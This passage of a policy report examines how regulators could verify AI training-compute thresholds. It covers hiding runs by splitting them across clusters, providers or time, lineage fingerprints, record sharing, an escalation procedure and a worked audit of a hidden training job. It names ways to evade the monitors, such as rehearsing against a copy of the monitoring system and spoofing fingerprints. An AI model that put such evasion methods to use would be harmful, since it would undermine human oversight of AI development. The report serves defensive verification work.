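| 10^25 FLOP, EU threshold | 34 | 544 GH200s | 160 billion | $31 million | 6.4×10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8×10^25 FLOP, as for Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | 31,250 A100s | 250 billion | $441 million | 1.2×10^25 FLOP |
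| 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | 180 billion | $3.8 billion | 2.1×10^25 FLOP |

The targets count only useful computation, after subtracting what the slow connections waste. In the Llama case, about 85% of the computation is wasted, mainly because averaging hundreds of separately trained copies makes each copy's contribution less valuable. The model must also fit in one small cluster's memory, so it has 250 billion parameters instead of Llama's 405 billion. To use up the planned computation, the developer trains this smaller model on far more text than is efficient. The result is about as good as a model that one data centre could train with 1.2×10^25 FLOP.

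The 625 clusters together have almost the same computing power as the hypothetical site. That site could do the same useful work in about 110 days, or train an equally good model in about 35. Splitting the hardware makes the run take two years instead of one to four months.

It also increases the total that the law counts. To achieve the effect of 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the clusters perform about 2.5×10^26, nearly all of them to update the weights. A developer that split its hardware to escape registration would therefore end up with a model well above both California's threshold and the EU's, although the regulator would have difficulty finding out that the model exists.

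Whether anyone would wait two years depends on how fast the rest of the field moves. A long run isn't worthwhile if a rival can start later with better chips, better methods and more money, and still finish first. Rahman estimates that at today's rates of progress, a run should last no longer than about four and a half months. The 740 days apply under a treaty that has slowed progress considerably, so the simulation is a more serious warning for such a treaty than for the EU's current law. To exceed the EU threshold in four and a half months, a developer would need more than five times as many clusters as the table gives, and the extra clusters would lower efficiency further.

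Some of the simulation's assumptions favour the developer. They assume that it never runs out of good training text, although the Llama case would use well over 100 trillion tokens, and that none of its clusters delays the others. The estimates of waste come from experiments with at most 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion parameters, so the figures for hundreds of clusters are extrapolations. Rahman usually extrapolated pessimistically, and Covenant-72B did better than the simulator had predicted. The result for the EU threshold, with 34 clusters, relies on much less extrapolation than the result for California's threshold.

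Seferis and Fist's procedure would not find these clusters, because no cloud provider keeps records of them. Rahman also considers monitoring internet traffic almost useless, because each cluster needs less than 40 megabits per second and the developer can vary the timing and route the data through other servers. A limit on memory would help more. A cluster of 50 A100s has 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory, three times as much as one of 16 H100s, although both compute at about the same speed. If the rules also required developers to register clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes, the developer would need about five times as many clusters for an equally good model, and reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more.

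The most promising countermeasures rely on the size of the operation. The developer has to buy thousands of chips, rent hundreds of rooms and employ people to install and repair the machines, any of whom could report the operation. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports, and Rahman proposes a similar scheme for unauthorised training. A chip registry would also make it hard to buy that many chips unnoticed. These measures should work better against a company than against a state.

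### A record of each model's ancestry

Ownership records, shared bills and network traffic connect jobs indirectly. The lineage record, which can show where training data came from, can also connect them through the model itself, if each declaration includes fingerprints of the job's starting and final weights. For the example split in time, the record would look like this:

| Provider | Starting weights | Final weights | Computation |
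|---|---|---|---|
| first | random, from a declared seed | K1 | 4×10^24 FLOP |
| second | K1 | K2 | 4×10^24 FLOP |
| third | K2 | K3 | 4×10^24 FLOP |

Whatever names are on the accounts, a verifier who has the finished model, K3, can follow the fingerprints back to the random starting weights and add up the compute used by each job, which totals 1.2×10^25 FLOP. If a model combines several others, the verifier follows every branch and counts each earlier job once. If the three providers train in parallel, the same fingerprints appear at all of them after each exchange, because all the copies then hold the same weights.

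This matters most for splits in time, which leave few other traces. Moving the weights from one provider to the next takes a single transfer of 200 gigabytes, or several times that with the other data the training program needs. A transfer of that size would not look unusual to a cloud provider, and a courier could carry the data on a hard drive.

A developer might break the chain by changing the weights slightly between jobs. The second provider's job would then start from weights with a new fingerprint and no recorded origin. A rule could make that a violation in itself by extending Shavit's requirement so that every job must start from either a declared seed or weights already in the record.

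The weak point is that customers would supply their own fingerprints unless the chips signed them, because cloud providers normally can't look at a customer's weights. Seferis and Fist quote an estimate of two to four years for building the necessary technology into AI chips and servers. Until then, a lineage record is a self-report, though one that the customer has to keep consistent across three providers. The verifier also needs a finished model to trace, and won't have one if the developer trains in secret and never releases the result.

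| Split | Evidence that joins the parts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| In time | lineage record; shared records of large jobs | customer supplies false fingerprints |
| Across accounts | verified ownership; source of funds | shell companies hide the owner |
| In parallel across providers | traffic between sites; matching fingerprints | training that needs little communication |
| Across small clusters | chip registry; purchases; staff | state secrecy; unregistered chips |

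### What sharing records would cost

Most of these methods require competitors to tell each other, or a regulator, about their customers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power and also develop AI models or have close ties to companies that do. If they exchanged job records directly, each could learn about its rivals' plans.

Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict this kind of exchange. They point to a precedent in computer security, where the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said companies could share information about threats without raising antitrust concerns if they designed the exchange well. Egan and Heim want similar guidance for cloud providers, or a law that protects the providers.

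Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, which lets two parties find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. Providers could use it to look for customers they have in common, and perhaps for matching fingerprints of model weights. But it finds only matching entries, so three shell companies with different names would not match unless the lists also contained their verified owners.

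Seferis and Fist would send the records to a central regulator, with codes in place of customers' names. This protects customers only partly, because someone has to know which company each code stands for. Otherwise providers couldn't use the same code for the same customer, and the regulator couldn't add up the jobs. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That protects privacy better, but a provider that sees a job of 4×10^24 FLOP has no such grounds, because suspicion arises only after someone has combined the records.

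Customer checks can be expensive, as they are in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime. Checks on AI customers should cost far less, because few companies rent thousands of chips. However, to find the parts of split runs, a regulator has to collect records of jobs well below the legal threshold. Seferis and Fist suggest starting at a hundredth of the threshold, which in the EU would mean collecting records of every job above 10^23 FLOP. Many more companies would then have to explain their work, and smaller cloud providers would find the checks harder to afford than the largest ones would.

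Split jobs are also harder to find when they cross national borders. European courts have twice struck down agreements for transferring personal data to the US, and customers abroad may not want an American provider to report on them. Heim and colleagues propose that the provider report to the government of the customer's own country, if that country is an ally and agrees to exchange some of the information. A customer can also use a provider in a country outside the scheme. If one of the three providers in the example is in such a country, the shared records add up to 8×10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold.

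## What to do when declaration and evidence disagree

When a declaration and the evidence disagree, the verifier has to find out why, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. He cites the overconfident assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

### Innocent causes

| Possible cause | Sign that it is the real cause | Sign of deception |
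|---|---|---|
| Faulty chip or memory | the same machine fails on unrelated test jobs | the failures follow one job from machine to machine |
| Software change | rerunning the job with the new version gives a match | neither the old nor the new version gives a match |
| Wrong clock | one correction fixes every entry from that machine | each entry needs a different correction |
| Wrong metadata, such as the batch size | the corrected value gives an exact match | no possible value gives a match |
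| Fault in the verifier's equipment | the alarm also sounds during known honest work | equipment from another maker finds the same mismatch |

An innocent explanation implies other facts that the verifier can check. Suppose a server's clock at the invented site was 20 minutes slow. Every entry from that server should then be stamped 20 minutes early. The error could explain why job B seems to start before job A has finished, but not why the chips seem to have been training for another 12.6 days.

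The direction of the errors is also evidence. If an operator made 40 mistakes in its declared computation for reasons unrelated to the rules, about half should overstate the amount. The probability that 36 or more would understate it by chance is about one in ten million. But some honest mistakes go only one way. An engineer who forgets to log jobs will always understate the total, so the verifier has to find out how the mistakes arose before treating the pattern as suspicious.

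### Errors that are always excused

The parties have to tolerate some unexplained errors, because no large site runs without faults, but an operator can hide false entries within that tolerance. Suppose faults normally affect 0.5% of samples, and the parties agree to ignore failures up to that rate. An operator whose faults affect only 0.1% of samples could falsify another 0.4% of its record without exceeding the limit. At the invented site, that would hide about 4×10^22 FLOP in June and 5×10^23 over a year, which is five times the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models.

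Testing the system for typical faults in advance, as Cankaya proposes, helps the parties choose the limit but doesn't stop an operator from using it up. They could also log every excused error with its claimed cause and fully investigate a few chosen at random. In this example, four out of five excused errors come from false entries, so three investigations would have a 99% chance of including at least one false entry.

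### From a mismatch to a finding

Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a procedure in which disclosure and investigation increase until they can attribute the mismatch to either technical error or malice. He leaves the steps open because they are partly a political question. One possible sequence is:

1. Repeat the measurement. The verifier tests its own equipment and measures again, if possible with equipment from another maker. It has to show that the mismatch is real before the operator has to explain anything.
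2. Ask for the record. The operator has to produce the original data, the logs and a written explanation by a deadline. The burden of proof moves to the operator, which made the declaration and keeps the records.
3. Sample more. The verifier works out what else would be true if the explanation were correct, and draws new samples to test it. It has to show that the failures exceed the agreed rate or contradict the explanation.
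4. Inspect the site. The verifier has to state its grounds, and the operator has to admit the inspectors and let them see the machines, storage and staff.
5. Make a finding. The verifier has to prove a deliberate violation, while the operator has to account for any chip-hours that remain unexplained.

This order protects an honest operator, because repeating a measurement or checking the logs should resolve most mismatches before anyone learns much about the operator's business.

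A guilty operator might refuse to cooperate when the records would expose it. Baker and colleagues note that the verifier could presume that a refusal means a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The agreement could also make refusal itself a procedural violation. The verifier would then only have to show that the operator failed to hand over a record it had promised to keep.

A finding of procedural violation is useful when the verifier can prove neither error nor malice. If the logs are missing, a verifier that could only find error or malice would have to excuse the loss or make an accusation it couldn't support. The penalty for losing records needs to be substantial, though. If it is much lower than the penalty for what the records would reveal, an operator about to be exposed will delete them.

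Rival countries have inspected each other's sites before. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container large enough to hold a banned missile, and Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Those inspectors could recognise a violation by its size, but a hidden training run on chips the verifier already knows about takes up no extra space. An inspector at the invented site would therefore need the logs and stored weights as well as access to the building.

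Some equipment could also enforce a finding, for instance by switching off chips. Baker and colleagues advise caution with such mechanisms and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Otherwise a government could use a disputed mismatch as a pretext for shutting down a competitor.

### When cheating pays

Cankaya takes his account of deterrence from *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. The paper concerns adversaries that want to cheat without being exposed, and Shavit assumes the same kind of adversary. Cheating is deterred when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. Unlike an openly hostile attacker, which can try again after every failure, a covert adversary is exposed the first time it fails, so random checks need to catch only one instance of cheating.

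Suppose the hidden training in job B would earn the operator €50 million by getting a better model to customers sooner. The operator has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, so the maximum EU fine is €300 million. The verifier has a 60% chance of noticing the mismatch and, if it does, a 90% chance of proving a violation. The overall chance of a fine is therefore 54%, and the expected fine is €162 million, so the operator would expect to lose money by cheating.

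If the verifier accepts most excuses and proves a violation in only a quarter of cases, the overall chance of a finding falls to 15% and the expected fine to €45 million. Cheating then becomes profitable, even though the detectors are as good as before. Deterrence depends on the chance of a finding, which can be far lower than the chance of an alarm.

Weak penalties have a similar effect. If the authority usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the operator would pay €30 million when caught, and even certain detection would not deter it. Nor would certain detection deter a company with a turnover of €1 billion, even if it received the full fine. Real companies also risk prosecution or losing customers, which makes cheating less attractive than the fines alone suggest.

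If a state is caught, its rival might leave the agreement and resume training. That is a strong deterrent if the state values the agreement, but one that expects a decisive military advantage may accept the risk. Cankaya wants any evasion to be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. He doesn't settle how small that is, and asks other researchers how many covert training runs, and of what size, would defeat an agreement to slow development.

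Tests may also overstate detection rates. Cankaya points out that an attacker can build a copy of the monitoring system, practise in secret and use only the methods that work. The attacker would still have to get past every layer of defence at the same time, on every attempt. Switching off a monitor wouldn't be enough, because the verifier would notice the missing fingerprints. The attacker would have to make the monitor send plausible fingerprints that also withstand later checks.

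### How six layers combine

Baker and colleagues organise verification into six "largely independent" layers. A full version of any layer could verify compliance alone, and the others would provide backup.

| Layer | What it could show if job B was hidden training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | the chips loaded training code | untrusted suppliers; unsolved technical problems |
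| Network taps and analysis | very few answers left the site | strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chips |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters, and re-execution | training pattern in the current; reruns that don't match | needs trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | an engineer reports that training never stopped | depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
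| Interviews | staff disagree about which customers they served | some people lie well |
| National intelligence | a source or an intercepted message mentions the run | third parties can hardly check it |

If the layers fail independently, the chance that all of them miss a violation is the product of their individual miss rates. Suppose each of the three technical layers catches 70% of hidden training runs and misses 30%. All three then miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so together they catch 97.3%.

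Suppose there is a 20% chance that a single compromised supplier has put a flaw in all three devices, causing them to fail together. If they otherwise catch 97.3% of runs as before, the overall detection rate falls to about 78%. Adding a fourth device from the same supplier, with the same 70% detection rate, would raise this only to 79%. A whistleblower programme that caught just 30% of runs would raise it to 84%, because engineers could still report runs that the flawed devices missed.

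The layers share other weaknesses. Taps and sensors may send their evidence to the same trusted computers, so one fault there could invalidate both. If the operator leaves chips off the inventory, every check that starts from the inventory will miss them. A government that runs a secret project with a small, loyal staff weakens both whistleblower programmes and interviews. The designers of a system therefore have to make its layers "largely independent" and can't assume they are because there are several of them.

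Cankaya requires the computers that check each other to use independently sourced parts and to share as little code as possible. He notes that aircraft, railways and spacecraft already use several computers that compare results, but mainly to protect against faults. Accidental faults often strike one machine at a time, whereas an attacker looks for a flaw that all the machines share.

A verifier that combines layers must also decide how many must agree before it acts. If each of the three technical layers wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of honest cases, at least one will do so in about 3%. Requiring two alarms reduces that to 0.03%, but it also reduces detection from 97.3% to 78%, assuming the layers are independent. The verifier can use both rules at different steps of the escalation sequence. It can ask for a record after a single alarm, since providing one is little trouble for an honest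 operator, and wait for a second kind of evidence before inspecting the site.

### The audit of job B

Suppose the invented site has current probes, network taps and Shavit's random snapshots of the weights. The operator declares that job A switches to inference at 08:40 on 18 June but secretly keeps training its model. The current still follows the pattern of training, so thousands of probes raise an alarm.

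The verifier first repeats the measurement. It has 50 chips run the declared model on test requests while its staff watch. The alarms on those chips stop, and start again when the chips return to job B. A second set of probes, from another maker, gives the same result. The probes are working, but the alarm could still come from legitimate work that was missing from the reference recordings.

The verifier asks for the record. The operator explains that it installed new software that morning for serving customers. This is plausible, since an update would change the work on every chip at once. But if it were true, the new software would reproduce the measured current in a witnessed test, and about 88 terabytes of text would cross the taps by the end of the month. The test produces a different current, and by 30 June the taps have recorded only 2 terabytes. The operator now says that most of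 the requests came from its own researchers, inside the site.

To test the new explanation, the verifier takes a further sample of 20 chips, chosen at random. Together they should have about 25 snapshots from job B. The weights in each snapshot should match the corresponding part of job A's final model, whether the requests came from customers or researchers. None of the 25 matches. A memory fault might corrupt one or two snapshots, but not all of them. The operator could claim that it had installed updated versions of the model, but then it would have to produce those versions, and each snapshot would have to match one.

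The verifier now has evidence from the current, the traffic and the weights, and inspects the site at short notice. Inspectors secure the stored data and interview the engineers separately. They load a checkpoint from 22 June and the training data that followed it into the trusted cluster, then repeat the training up to the next checkpoint. The result matches the stored checkpoint, so job B was training. If the operator had deleted the checkpoints, the inspectors could not have run this test, but the missing files would have been a procedural violation.

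The finding is that the model was trained with 1.04×10^25 FLOP instead of the declared 6×10^24, and that the operator should have notified the European Commission. Whether the operator lied is a separate question. If someone had chosen the wrong label in a form, the job would still be listed as training in the scheduling system and the budget, and the engineers would still have called it that. An operator who is lying has to change those records too, or explain why they disagree with the declaration. Here the operator also gave two false explanations, which makes an honest mistake hard to believe.

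An honest operator would have had a much shorter audit. The witnessed test would have reproduced the current, the traffic would have matched the declared number of requests, and the verifier would have closed the case after recording new reference readings. To tell the two cases apart, the verifier needed evidence that the operator couldn't rewrite. With only the operator's own logs, the verifier might have accepted the first explanation and ended the investigation.

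### Readiness and cost

No operator could buy the full set of equipment in this example today. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially. They recommend testing these layers through pilot programmes and red-teaming, in which specialists try to defeat a system before a real opponent does. They suggest that the attackers could come from companies, intelligence agencies or a contest run by the US standards institute NIST.

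Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is running a pilot. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a system that combines network taps with *DiFR*, the statistical test of inference, on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The firm is also working on fingerprinting network traffic, analysing power use and wiping memory. A pilot on a single rack can show whether the parts work together on real hardware, but it will not establish how they would perform across 10,000 chips or against an operator trying to defeat them.

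In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton wants the British government to join existing projects through its AI Security Institute before starting its own. He sees verification as a source of economic growth and international influence for the UK. Milton runs Amodo, so he has a commercial interest in the proposal, but public funding would also support work that has few customers until governments reach an agreement.

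Cankaya's design has not been built yet. One unsolved problem is how two mutually distrusting processors should report a disagreement, since a state that controls the building could try to block the report.

He expects governments and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%. The invented site's chips would cost about $400 million at $40,000 each, so the limit would be $40 million and the ideal would be below $4 million. Nobody has shown that a complete system could meet these targets.

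Opinions on whether verification is ready depend partly on the kind of agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, states could verify many agreements without speculative advances. Existing hardware would be enough for some, while others would need major investment. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of Gladstone AI, which assessed catastrophic AI risk for the US government, is more sceptical. In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he imagines Trump and Xi agreeing to stop AI development after a disaster, and says the US lacks the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped.

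The two views are compatible. Governments that negotiate an agreement over several years have time to build and test monitors, whereas an emergency halt would have to rely on whatever was already in place. Harris's scenario is therefore a reason to fund pilots and red-teaming before there is an agreement to verify.
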